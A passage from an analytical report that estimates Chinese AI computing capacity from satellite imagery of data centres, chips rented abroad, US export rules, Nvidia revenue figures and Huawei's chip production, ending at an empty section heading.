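To get from power to chips, the analysts have to know or guess the type of chip. Sometimes the owner has disclosed it. More often they assume that the building contains whatever the owner was acquiring about three months before it opened. They then divide:

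number of chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × 1.74)

The factor of 1.74 covers everything else in the building's computer halls that draws power, such as ordinary processors, memory and networking. Epoch AI took it from an Nvidia Blackwell system and also uses it for servers from other makers.

Epoch AI's cooling model could in theory be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Where Epoch had another figure, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of it, although Epoch had tuned the model partly on the same data. Epoch expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause much larger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

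US sites often have air-quality permits that list the backup generators, which gives the analysts a second way to estimate power. The analysts don't mention permits as a basis for their estimates in China. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI has published its method but not detailed instructions for reading the images, so an outsider can repeat the calculations more easily than the counts taken from the images.

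### Huawei's campus at Horinger

The most detailed public estimate for a Chinese site is of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined the campus's three zones, whose three-storey buildings are nearly identical. The buildings in the north zone have few or no cooling towers, so they probably don't house powerful AI chips. Cottier and Bye excluded them and estimated 286 MW of IT power for four buildings in the other two zones.

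A finished building may still be empty, so the researchers also looked for signs of operation. One image shows what seems to be water vapour above a cooling tower. In another, some fans have coloured "ghosts", which appear when a fan moves while the satellite is recording the different colours. At an Alibaba site in Zhangbei, near Beijing, snow lay in the fan openings of some chillers. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) infers that these chillers were off, since warm air would have melted the snow.

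By August 2026, three of the four Horinger buildings were running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the fourth will open in December, three months after a local government announced that the building's completion paperwork was done.

The three working buildings have room for about 224 MW, but Epoch AI counts only 170 MW because about 76% of the racks in the Horinger New Area are reportedly occupied. That figure covers the whole district, where China Daily also lists projects by China Mobile and China Telecom, so Huawei's buildings could be much fuller or emptier.

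Cottier and Bye inferred the types of chip from Epoch AI's estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming a lag of four months between sale and use. They estimated that the first building has a mix of Ascend 910Bs and 910Cs and the others have only 910Cs, for a total of about 8,000 910Bs and 105,000 910Cs. They rate the 910C at 0.76 H100e, slightly below the 0.77 used in most of the earlier conversions, so the 910Cs provide about 80,000 of the site's 81,000 H100e.

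The estimate of 81,000 H100e has a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Uncertainty in the cooling model explains only part of that width. That uncertainty is a factor of 1.4 either way, which alone would give an 80% range of 58,000 to 113,000. The rest comes from assumptions about occupancy and chips. For instance, if every rack in the three buildings were full, the estimate would rise to about 107,000.

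The power estimate has some independent support. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish news report, says that Epoch AI compared its cooling-based estimate of 286 MW with the capacities of the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW). Those capacities are 6% above and 20% below the estimate.

The chip count is harder to check. Cottier and Bye note that Horinger would have used about 11% of the 907,000 910Cs that Huawei had sold by March 2026, which is plausible for one of its flagship sites. But they also inferred the type of chip from the same sales estimates, so this comparison tests only whether the number is too large. Adding Horinger's chips to Huawei's sales when calculating a national total would also count them twice.

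Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of the largest US site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, partly because its chips are less efficient. Nvidia's GB200 system delivers 2.3 times as much computing per watt as a system of 384 Ascend 910Cs, according to a SemiAnalysis comparison in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. With Blackwells instead of Ascends, Horinger's 170 MW would support about 186,000 H100e, still only a sixth of Colossus 2's capacity.

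### VNET's campus at Ulanqab

VNET, a Chinese data-centre operator, has a larger campus in Ulanqab. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that it has 221 MW of IT power and 123,000 H100e, in four buildings that opened between July and December 2025. The evidence that these buildings are running is weaker than the evidence for Horinger. Epoch AI estimated the opening dates by adding three months, for installing equipment, to the date each building looked complete.

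Epoch AI assumes the chips are Ascend 910Cs. At 0.77 H100e each, 123,000 H100e is about 160,000 chips, and 221 MW is about 1.4 kW per chip. Dividing by 1.74 leaves about 800 watts for the chip itself. The figures are consistent with one another, but this doesn't show that the chips are there.

Some of VNET's lead over Horinger may come from different assumptions. Epoch AI mentions no discount for empty racks at VNET. If only 76% of the racks there were occupied, as it assumes for Horinger, VNET's 221 MW would fall to 168 MW, almost the same as Horinger's 170 MW. Epoch AI also assumes about 1.5 kW per chip at Horinger. Under both assumptions, VNET's campus would have roughly 80,000 H100e instead of 123,000.

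Huawei's sales are another reason for caution. Together the two campuses would hold about 265,000 910Cs, or 29% of all those sold by March 2026. The share would have been higher when VNET's buildings opened because, with a four-month lag, their 160,000 chips had to be among those Huawei had sold by August 2025. That may be possible, but it would make VNET's tenant an unusually large customer.

Official statistics allow a rough check of the estimates for both sites. According to China Daily, the data-centre cluster that includes Ulanqab and Hohhot, where Horinger is located, had 273,000 petaflops of AI computing power in May 2026. Epoch AI's estimates for the two campuses that month add up to 164,000 H100e. If the official figure refers to 8-bit arithmetic, the whole cluster had about 138,000 H100e, less than the estimated total for the two campuses. If it refers to 16-bit arithmetic, the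 cluster had about 276,000 H100e, and the two campuses would make up 59% of it. So either the official figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic or at least one of the estimates is too high.

### The same power with different chips

The type of chip affects the compute estimate more than any plausible error in the power estimate. Zhangbei has 169 MW, almost the same as Horinger, but Epoch AI estimates its compute at only 32,000 H100e because it assumes that Alibaba filled the site with Nvidia H20s.

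The same substitution at VNET's campus gives the following results. The H20 row uses the ratio of power to computing at Zhangbei, and the B200 row uses SemiAnalysis's factor of 2.3:

| Chip assumed | Chips in 221 MW | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 280,000 | 42,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 160,000 | 123,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 113,000 | 283,000 |

The highest figure is nearly seven times the lowest, and the building would look much the same from above in each case.

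Blackwells on this scale are unlikely, since smugglers would have had to bring in more than 100,000 for one campus. H20s are more realistic, because Chinese companies could import them without a special licence until April 2025, and VNET's first building opened that July. If only that building held H20s, its 38 MW would provide about 7,000 H100e instead of 21,000, and the campus total would fall to about 109,000. The site might then serve more users than one would expect from its H100e figure, because the H20 is good at running finished models.

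### Whose chips they are

Epoch AI lists ByteDance as both the owner and user of the chips at VNET's campus, and marks both entries "speculative". VNET has said the campus is oriented towards large language models and handles training-related requests, which fits ByteDance but also several of its competitors.

If ByteDance owns the chips, its holdings include 123,000 H100e there, well over twice the largest fleet anyone has claimed for DeepSeek. If it rents them, they count towards the compute it can access but not towards its holdings. If the tenant is another company, the estimate isn't evidence about ByteDance's compute. The images don't show which of these is true, and the statistical error ranges don't account for this uncertainty.

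Huawei owns the Horinger campus, but it is unclear who uses it. Cottier and Bye expect it to serve a variety of customers, so its 81,000 H100e count as Huawei's holdings, and an unknown share of them also counts as compute that other labs can access. Alibaba probably uses its own site at Zhangbei, though the users could include its cloud customers as well as its researchers.

Satellite images also tend to miss small or scattered fleets. Epoch AI acknowledges that it may overlook many sites below 100 MW, and some data centres have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Hopper chips are rated at no more than about 700 watts each, so with the usual factor of 1.74, the 50,000 attributed to DeepSeek in 2025 would have needed at most about 61 MW. SemiAnalysis believed they were in more than one place. Failing to find them in satellite images would therefore have been weak evidence that they didn't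 exist.

### DeepSeek's plans for Ulanqab

DeepSeek reportedly intends to build a much larger site in the same city. In September 2026, Bloomberg, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the lab planned to deploy at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. TechNode, relaying the report, adds that DeepSeek wants the chips to serve users and has no current plans to train models on them.

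By coincidence, Epoch AI's estimate for VNET's campus implies the same number of 910Cs. Those chips probably exist and may be ByteDance's, while the chips in DeepSeek's figure are ones it hopes to install.

Epoch AI's projection for a future building at Horinger implies that a 950DT provides about 0.5 H100e and needs about 1.8 kW, including its share of the server and network. DeepSeek's 160,000 chips would therefore provide roughly 80,000 H100e and need roughly 285 MW. H100e doesn't account for memory, so the total may understate the chips' value for serving users.

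According to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*, Bloomberg described a site of roughly 1 GW that could begin partial operation in late 2027 or early 2028. The 160,000 chips would use 29% to 40% of that power, depending on whether the gigawatt includes cooling. This is consistent with TechNode's statement that the chips are only part of the eventual capacity. DeepSeek has not confirmed the project, and The Next Web could not establish whether anyone had signed a contract. The Next Web also mentions reports that DeepSeek is developing its own chip, which could later reduce its need for Huawei's.

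The schedule depends on how many 950DTs Huawei can make, and the known installations so far hold far fewer than DeepSeek would need. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT*, a Russian report, describes a cluster that Huawei and China Telecom launched in Shanghai in September 2026, which can hold up to 1,024 of the chips. DeepSeek would need more than 150 times as many.

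A data centre that has opened may still be far from full. In Ulanqab, the energy company Envision has brought online a data centre designed for up to a million AI chips, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*, but the article gives no count of chips installed. Similarly, a single unnamed source told Bloomberg that Z.ai had finished a 1 GW data centre with only Chinese chips and switched on part of it, according to Tom's Hardware. A site of that size full of Ascends would have several hundred thousand H100e. Yet when Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre hubs, they found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger's 81,000: VNET's campus and another Huawei campus, at Wuhu. Either they missed Z.ai's site, or most of its capacity has no chips yet.

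DeepSeek's plan should become easier to check as construction proceeds. At VNET's campus, chillers were visible in February 2025, before any building had a complete roof and about five months before the first opened.

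## Compute rented outside China

Satellite images of Chinese sites do not show a large part of the compute that Chinese labs use, because many of the best chips available to them are in other countries and owned by others. A lab can rent Nvidia Blackwell chips in Malaysia or Japan that it could not legally import, and its engineers can run training jobs on them from Beijing.

By renting, a lab can gain access to far more compute than it owns. ByteDance reportedly plans to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, equivalent to roughly 90,000 H100s. That is about nine times the compute that each of several big internet companies had obtained in licensed H200s by November 2026.

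### The law at the end of 2026

US rules have long treated buying a chip and renting one differently. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the 2023 restriction on selling advanced chips to companies headquartered in China also covers their foreign subsidiaries (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). A Malaysian subsidiary of ByteDance therefore can't simply buy Blackwells for its own data centre, so another company has to own the ones it uses.

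Most of the industry considered renting lawful. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier BIS advice that providing computing capacity fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. As late as May 2026, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described such rentals as neither clandestine nor illicit.

The remote-access rule of 19 November 2026 applies to large rentals, but its threshold is low for current hardware. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 334 B200s or five GB200 racks exceed it, and ByteDance plans a cluster of 500 racks. Operators can't avoid the rule by spreading Chinese customers over several linked sites. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future chips.

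The rule does not cover some large rentals. It leaves out data centres in the United States because the chips in them have not been exported. ByteDance has rented Nvidia chips in the United States from the cloud company Oracle, according to a report by The Information summarised in TweakTown's *Loophole*. The Vanguard USA notes an exemption for "commercial recommender systems", so ByteDance could presumably keep renting chips abroad to choose videos for its users.

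The rule may also face legal challenges. BIS now claims that its 2023 rule already prohibited renting when Chinese companies were a data centre's main users, which Morrison Foerster calls contestable. WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it power over remote access, apparently because it believed it needed the law changed. The House passed the bill in January 2026, but the Senate had not by mid-November, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*.

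Mint also reports that Nvidia has told customers it won't sell to anyone who rents out more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. Every published estimate of rented compute predates these changes, so the amount could fall sharply in 2027 even if those estimates were correct.

### What the documents show

A rental can involve a company that owns the building, another that owns the chips, and a third that uses them. Most documents cover only part of this chain.

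The evidence for the building and the chips' owner is good at Oracle's site in Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore, but Epoch AI names no user. The data-centre company DayOne announced a partnership there with a "leading global tech company" that it didn't name. Oracle then announced that it was opening a cloud region in Batam, and later reports said that Oracle was leasing DayOne's data centres in Indonesia. Finally, DayOne posted a video that gave the site's IT power as 72 MW and showed the cooling fans turning. From these sources and satellite images, Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* estimates that the site has B200s and B300s equivalent to 84,000 H100s.

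The gap is more serious in Johor, the Malaysian state across the water from Singapore. Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 because they strained its land, water and energy, and Malaysia attracted Chinese technology companies instead, according to The Star's *How Malaysia's data centres became the engine powering China's AI ambitions* (2025). Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* puts DayOne's campus there at 473 MW of IT power and 584,000 H100e. That is about seven times Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger campus. Epoch AI lists the owner of the chips as unknown.

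BeBeez reports that DayOne has partnered with Oracle to serve ByteDance. ChinaTalk treats a ByteDance–Oracle cluster in Johor as the largest uncertainty in its estimate of rented compute. That cluster may well be at DayOne's Nusajaya site, but DayOne has another Malaysian site, at Kempas, and ByteDance may not be the only customer at either.

More than half of the 584,000 H100e is also a projection. Epoch AI counted 282,000 in January 2026, when six buildings looked complete. Four more were nearly finished in April, and Epoch AI assumed they would take three months to complete and another three to reach full capacity.

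Announcements of data-centre capacity are a still weaker guide to Chinese use. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* tracked about 3 GW under construction in Malaysia. If those sites had as many chips per megawatt as Nusajaya, they would hold 3.7 million H100e, more than three times ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute that China rents abroad. But some of the buildings will contain ordinary servers, and some of the AI chips will serve customers from other countries.

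In December 2025, Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for access to 15,000 B200s (about 37,500 H100e), according to the Carnegie Endowment. If only the price had become public, an outsider could have estimated the number of chips by dividing the price by an hourly rate and the length of the contract. At $2 to $4 per chip-hour for three to five years, the estimate would have been between 6,800 and 22,800 chips.

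The Carnegie Endowment adds that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years. Contracts that long, unlike two-month rentals, give a lab almost the same use of the chips as ownership, but counting chips alone would not distinguish the two kinds of contract.

People familiar with the plan gave The Wall Street Journal the details of ByteDance's Malaysian cluster. Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, would buy 500 racks with 72 B200s each from the server maker Aivres, and would own and operate them. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* puts the value of Aolani's existing hardware at about $100 million, so adding $2.5 billion of racks would make its hardware holdings worth about 26 times as much. According to The Decoder, Aolani says that its customers do not own the chips,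 a condition essential to the deal's legality.

This was still a plan in March 2026. In one website's copy of Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026), the subheading said that ByteDance had "been able to acquire" B300s, but the text below it referred to B200s and said "if the plan goes through". Any racks that had not left for Malaysia by 19 November now need a US licence, because Aolani doesn't qualify for the exclusion for American companies. Oracle qualifies but must still observe the limit on Chinese customers.

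Converted to the same unit, the main cases are:

| Case | H100e | Status | Evidence for a Chinese user |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance and Aolani, Malaysia | 90,000 | Planned in March 2026 | Unnamed sources |
| Tencent and a Japanese provider | 37,500 | Deal made in December 2025 | Reported contract |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | 282,000 in early 2026; 584,000 projected for October | Operating | Indirect, through DayOne's work with Oracle |
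| Oracle Batam, Indonesia | 84,000 | Operating | None specific to the site |

The table adds up to about 494,000 H100e with the lower figure for Nusajaya and 796,000 with the higher one. Only 127,500 H100e of either total has a reported Chinese customer. The totals may also count some chips twice, since Aolani could install its racks in a building that DayOne owns.

Records of chips in data centres outside China may improve. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that Nvidia will require some foreign cloud providers to use its technology for tracking where chips are. Tracking could show whether rented chips really are abroad, which is in doubt for some providers. One is Megaspeed,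 a Singapore company under criminal investigation, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). Neither measure would by itself reveal who rents the chips.

### Two estimates of the total

ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that Chinese companies could use about 1.03 million H100e abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. The estimate comes from a Monte Carlo simulation of individual projects. ChinaTalk used tenders and press reports to assign ranges to the ByteDance–Oracle cluster in Johor, Tencent's and Alibaba's projects in Southeast Asia, and data centres in America, Europe and the rest of Asia. The range for INF Tech, a Chinese AI company that rents chips in Indonesia, was narrower because its GPU count was confirmed.

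The simulation then multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered clusters. Evidence for the multiplier is necessarily thin, yet raising it by 20% raises the whole estimate by 20%. ChinaTalk says the least understood part is Chinese access to "neoclouds", smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. It had heard many stories of Chinese customers asking neoclouds for compute, but not how many neoclouds had agreed.

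A month later, King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, put the amount between 670,000 and about 9 million H100e. The two ends come from different methods. For the upper one, King started with all the chips sold and removed those that Chinese companies could not be renting:

| Step | H100e remaining |
|---|---|
| Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon chips sold from 2022 to 2025 | 20 million |
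| Minus sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services | 16 million |
| Minus compute set aside for leading US labs | 11 million |
| After sorting through Nvidia's smaller customers | 9 million |

The 9 million is everything available for commercial rent, so Chinese companies could use that much only if nobody else outside the leading US labs rented anything. King calls the figure outsized compared with what journalists have reported. The starting figures are also too imprecise to find the Chinese share by subtraction. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Google's own chips alone at 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e, a range 1.4 million wide, which is twice King's lower bound.

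King's lower bound of 670,000 is the amount China reportedly rents, and she thinks the true figure is probably close to it if the reports are accurate. Unlike ChinaTalk, she adds nothing for undiscovered clusters. If both had started from the same known clusters, ChinaTalk's median would imply that about one in three rented chips were undiscovered. That is plausible because neither side of a rental deal has to publish the contract.

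The two estimates agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because both depend heavily on the same kind of press reports. If those reports wrongly attribute a campus the size of Nusajaya to ByteDance, both totals are much too high. Both could also be too low for late 2026, because Nusajaya's projected growth since the spring is about 300,000 H100e, nearly half of King's lower bound, and much of it could be for Chinese customers.

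"About a million" is a reasonable guess for spring 2026, though 500,000 or 2 million would not be very surprising.

### Whether distance rules out training

ChinaTalk adds that Chinese companies probably can't use this compute for large-scale training because of latency, the delay in sending data over long distances. A commenter on the article disagreed, arguing that latency doesn't prevent training and that rules on exporting Chinese users' data probably matter more.

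Latency to China matters little for training if all the chips are in one data centre in Johor, because the results they exchange never leave the building. The connection to China carries the training data at the start, instructions and progress reports during the run, and the finished model at the end. At about four bytes per token, the training data for DeepSeek's V3 would come to around 60 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could carry in 13 hours.

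Engineers can also travel to the servers instead of connecting remotely. In 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with training data on hard drives and rented about 300 servers there. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be about 2,400 chips, more than DeepSeek used for V3.

Larger companies train abroad too. Carnegie Endowment writes that Alibaba and ByteDance have used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to train their latest language models. The US government has also accused Moonshot of using Nvidia chips in East Asian data centres, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 there, that would explain the Blackwell pattern in its weights, and no chips would have to have been smuggled.

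Latency does prevent a lab from combining all its rented chips into one cluster. A signal takes more than 40 milliseconds to travel from Beijing to Johor and back, far too long for chips that must exchange results many times a second. A million H100e spread over dozens of sites can support many training runs at once, but the size of the largest run depends on the size of the largest site. ChinaTalk's claim is reasonable if it meant that latency limits the size of a single run.

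It is hard to test how much data rules limit Chinese labs' use of chips abroad. Public web text, which makes up much of the data for pre-training, contains few of the user records that such rules protect. The rules would matter more for a company that wants to train abroad on its Chinese users' conversations or serve those users from Malaysia. The 40-millisecond delay would hardly be noticeable in a chatbot, but every question would leave China. ByteDance has a large business outside China, so it can make fuller use of chips abroad than a lab whose users are nearly all Chinese.

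## Chipmakers' sales and Chinese chip production

Analysts can count chips when a company makes or sells them, even if they can't find out where the chips are. Because Nvidia and AMD publish accounts, estimates of the chips China bought legally have a much narrower range than estimates of rented compute. But the accounts rarely name the lab that received the chips.

Much of the public work relies on a single database. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* explains that the database combines financial reports, company disclosures and press coverage to estimate how many chips of each type the main companies have sold. ChinaTalk took most of its figures for Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips from this database, so agreement between the two sources is not independent confirmation.

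### Dividing revenue by price

Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue every quarter but seldom says how many chips it sold. Epoch AI takes the part of that revenue that comes from computing products, usually 80% to 85%, and leaves out networking equipment such as cables and switches. It then divides the computing revenue among the types of chip, relying mainly on remarks in Nvidia's earnings calls, and estimates a price for each:

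number of chips = computing revenue × share of one chip type ÷ average price

The H20 shows how this works. Nvidia's computing revenue was $102.3 billion in the financial year to January 2025, and China accounted for about 13% of the company's sales. The H20 was the main AI chip Nvidia could legally sell there. Epoch AI puts its average price at about $12,200 in 2024 and $11,400 in 2025, and H20 sales in spring 2025, just before the licence requirement, at $4.6 billion. A simple version of the calculation is therefore:

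$102.3 billion × 13% ÷ $12,200 ≈ 1.09 million chips

$4.6 billion ÷ $11,400 ≈ 0.40 million chips

The total of 1.49 million is almost exactly the number that ChinaTalk reports from Epoch AI's data, but it depends heavily on the price. At the highest and lowest prices that Epoch AI considers plausible, the same revenue would correspond to 1.24 million and 1.79 million H20s. Analysts cited by Reuters estimated that Nvidia shipped about a million in 2024, which fits the first line of the calculation, but they may have started from the same accounts.

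Nvidia also sells some chips inside complete servers. By one estimate, an eight-chip H100 server costs 38% more than the chips alone, so dividing server revenue by the price of a bare chip overestimates the number sold. Epoch AI widened its price ranges to allow for this.

In late 2025, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells by October of that year. His figures allowed a rare check on Epoch AI's model, which had produced estimates of 4.3 million and 2.54 million, 8% too high and 15% too low. That is a good result for a method that starts from revenue. But Huang excluded sales to China from both figures, so the check shows that the general approach works but doesn't test the H20 count.

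### What China bought legally

ChinaTalk gives the following totals for chips that Chinese customers could buy without smuggling:

| Chip | Number | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |
| AMD MI250X and MI308X | 35,500 | 22,000 |
| Total | 1,966,000 | 463,000 |

The 90% interval for the total is 395,000 to 570,000 H100e. Most of that width comes from the A100. Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for China but sold the A100 worldwide, so an analyst has to guess China's share of A100 sales. The AMD figure is small but doubtful. ChinaTalk credits Epoch AI with an estimate of 32,500 MI308Xs, but Epoch AI says in its method notes that it is unclear whether AMD ever shipped that chip in high volume.

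National totals like these can help test claims about a single lab. The 10,000 H800s that SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek and High-Flyer would be about 9% of the H800s sold to China, which is a lot for a hedge fund and its AI lab but possible. To have 50,000 H800s, DeepSeek would have needed 43% of the national supply, in competition with Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The 30,000 H20s in SemiAnalysis's breakdown are only 2% of the H20s sold, so the national total gives no reason to doubt that figure.

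The H20 trade almost stopped after April 2025. Even after the US agreed to license the chip again, Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call. At the price per chip that Epoch AI uses, that is about 4,400 chips.

### Billing in Singapore

Nvidia's accounts have also led people to overestimate how many chips China gets. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, Nvidia attributed 18% of its revenue to Singapore, which has too few data centres for that many chips. Some commentators took this as a sign of massive smuggling.

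Nvidia billed 18% of its revenue, about $23 billion, to customers in Singapore, but reported that shipments there made up less than 2% of revenue. Many international companies handle their purchasing through a Singapore office and have the hardware delivered elsewhere. Treating the whole $23 billion as sales to China would add more than 800,000 H100s, at 2024 prices, to an estimate of Chinese holdings. That is about six times the 140,000 smuggled chips that the Center for a New American Security estimated for 2024.

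Billing location can also hide Chinese purchases, such as when a Chinese company pays through a Singapore subsidiary. Conversely, Nvidia's revenue from China can overstate its AI chip sales there because it includes gaming cards. The H20 estimate has both weaknesses, because its 13% share matches what Nvidia reported for China by billing location. The $4.6 billion for spring 2025 is better evidence because it covers H20 sales specifically. Customs records track goods rather than invoices, but they have other problems.

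### Counts for single buyers

Omdia, a technology research firm, uses companies' published capital spending, server shipments and information from suppliers to estimate how many chips each large customer bought. The Financial Times reported in December 2024 that Omdia estimated ByteDance and Tencent had each bought about 230,000 Nvidia chips that year, including H20s.

Capital spending includes buildings and ordinary servers, so Omdia still has to estimate how much went on AI chips. Tencent publishes its spending, but ByteDance is private and does not, so ByteDance's figure must depend more on what suppliers say. The two companies also have quite different AI plans, so it would be a coincidence if they had bought the same number of chips.

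If all of these chips were H20s, each company would have added about 34,500 H100e. Together they would have taken about 42% of the year's H20s, as estimated by the revenue method. Both results are believable for China's largest internet companies. But Omdia counted orders, and some of the chips may have arrived in 2025 or gone to data centres abroad.

A Chinese chipmaker's accounts allow a better count for one buyer. Cambricon disclosed that a single customer, which most observers believe was ByteDance, provided 79.1% of its revenue in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Cambricon sold about 25,000 of its main chip, the Siyuan 590, that year. Separate press reports say that ByteDance bought about 20,000, or 80%, which is close to the customer's share of revenue. Those chips equal only about 5,200 H100e, however, so ByteDance's Nvidia purchases account for far more of its total compute.

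### H200 deliveries in 2026

In January 2026, Beijing agreed to allow imports of several hundred thousand Nvidia H200s. By May, the US had licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 each, but Nvidia had not delivered any, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The buyers had held back after guidance from the Chinese government.

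The first sizeable deliveries came in the summer. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*, citing the Financial Times, reported in August that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s. The article puts this at 2.5% of the more than 400,000 H200s approved for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent in January, but that figure counts only one of the two deliveries, which together make up about 5%.

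By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, which carries the Reuters story behind that figure, adds that small numbers came through intermediaries. If "several" means four to eight, the mainland had 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from the main deliveries. That is fairly close to the 80,000 to 110,000 that Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper sales would pay for, but Financial Express notes that Nvidia did not say how much of that revenue came from the H200.

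These sales were only about 2% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. Nvidia seems not to have expected them, since it had assumed in its outlook for the quarter that it would sell no data-centre computing products to China.

The August report supports the idea that Nvidia had not yet booked most of the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong as sales. At that time Nvidia held about 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers, and these may be mostly the same chips as those in Hong Kong.

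Chinese companies cannot make much use of the H200s while the chips are in Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware calculates that 500,000 H200s in servers would need about 625 MW, but all of Hong Kong's data centres have about 581 MW, most of it presumably in use. Estimates of China's working compute should therefore leave out the Hong Kong chips.

The Chinese government seems to want only a limited number of these chips on the mainland. In July, The Information reported that officials might approve fewer than 200,000 in total, for training, and wanted companies to run their finished models on Chinese chips.

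Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 graphics card could matter more. Reuters reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of these cards, which Nvidia can export under the current rules, at list prices totaling over $35 billion. That is about $11,700 per card, close to the price of an H20. Epoch AI's method covers only Nvidia's flagship AI chips, so these cards could be left out of the usual counts if Nvidia delivers them.

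### Dies, yield and memory

Huawei publishes much less about its AI chips than Nvidia does, so analysts estimate its production from the parts it can get. An Ascend chip contains logic dies, which are the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply the dies with data. The 910B has one logic die and the 910C has two. Whichever part is scarcer limits how many chips Huawei can finish.

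Factories print dies on round silicon wafers, and some of the dies have defects. The share that work is the yield. The calculation is:

good dies per month = wafers per month × dies per wafer × yield

In September 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascends that year, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. This would take about 1.46 million good dies. Each 910C die measures about 665 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI, so a standard wafer has room for roughly 80. The number of wafers then depends on the yield:

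| Yield | Good dies per wafer | Wafers needed per month | Share of SMIC's advanced capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 7,600 | 17% |
| 40% | 32 | 3,800 | 8% |
| 60% | 48 | 2,500 | 6% |

The last column uses Patel and colleagues' estimate that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. Even at a poor yield, SMIC could have made enough dies by giving Huawei a modest share of that capacity. But this doesn't show that SMIC did so, and it had other customers and more profitable phone chips to make.

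By the same arithmetic, 20,000 wafers a month with 80 dies each could produce at most 1.6 million Ascend dies a month, even if every die worked. The SemiAnalysis article's claim that they could produce "millions of Ascend die per month" is therefore wrong, and should say millions per year.

Huawei did not have to rely on SMIC, because it had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips. It got them through intermediaries, in breach of US export controls. SemiAnalysis's estimates imply that Huawei needed about 2 million dies across 2024 and 2025. The TSMC dies could have covered that even if Huawei had lost 30% of them while assembling the chips. Patel and colleagues still counted some SMIC dies, and expected the TSMC stock to last into 2026.

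They considered memory the real limit on Chinese chip production. Samsung sold China 11.4 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), including 7 million in the month between the announcement of US controls in December 2024 and the compliance deadline. Other suppliers brought the total to 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million Huawei 910Cs at about eight stacks each.

Epoch AI cites a teardown of a 910C that supports this account. It found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or its Korean competitor SK Hynix. The teardown confirms that Huawei used foreign parts, but it cannot show how many other chips contain them.

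### The conflicting figures for Huawei

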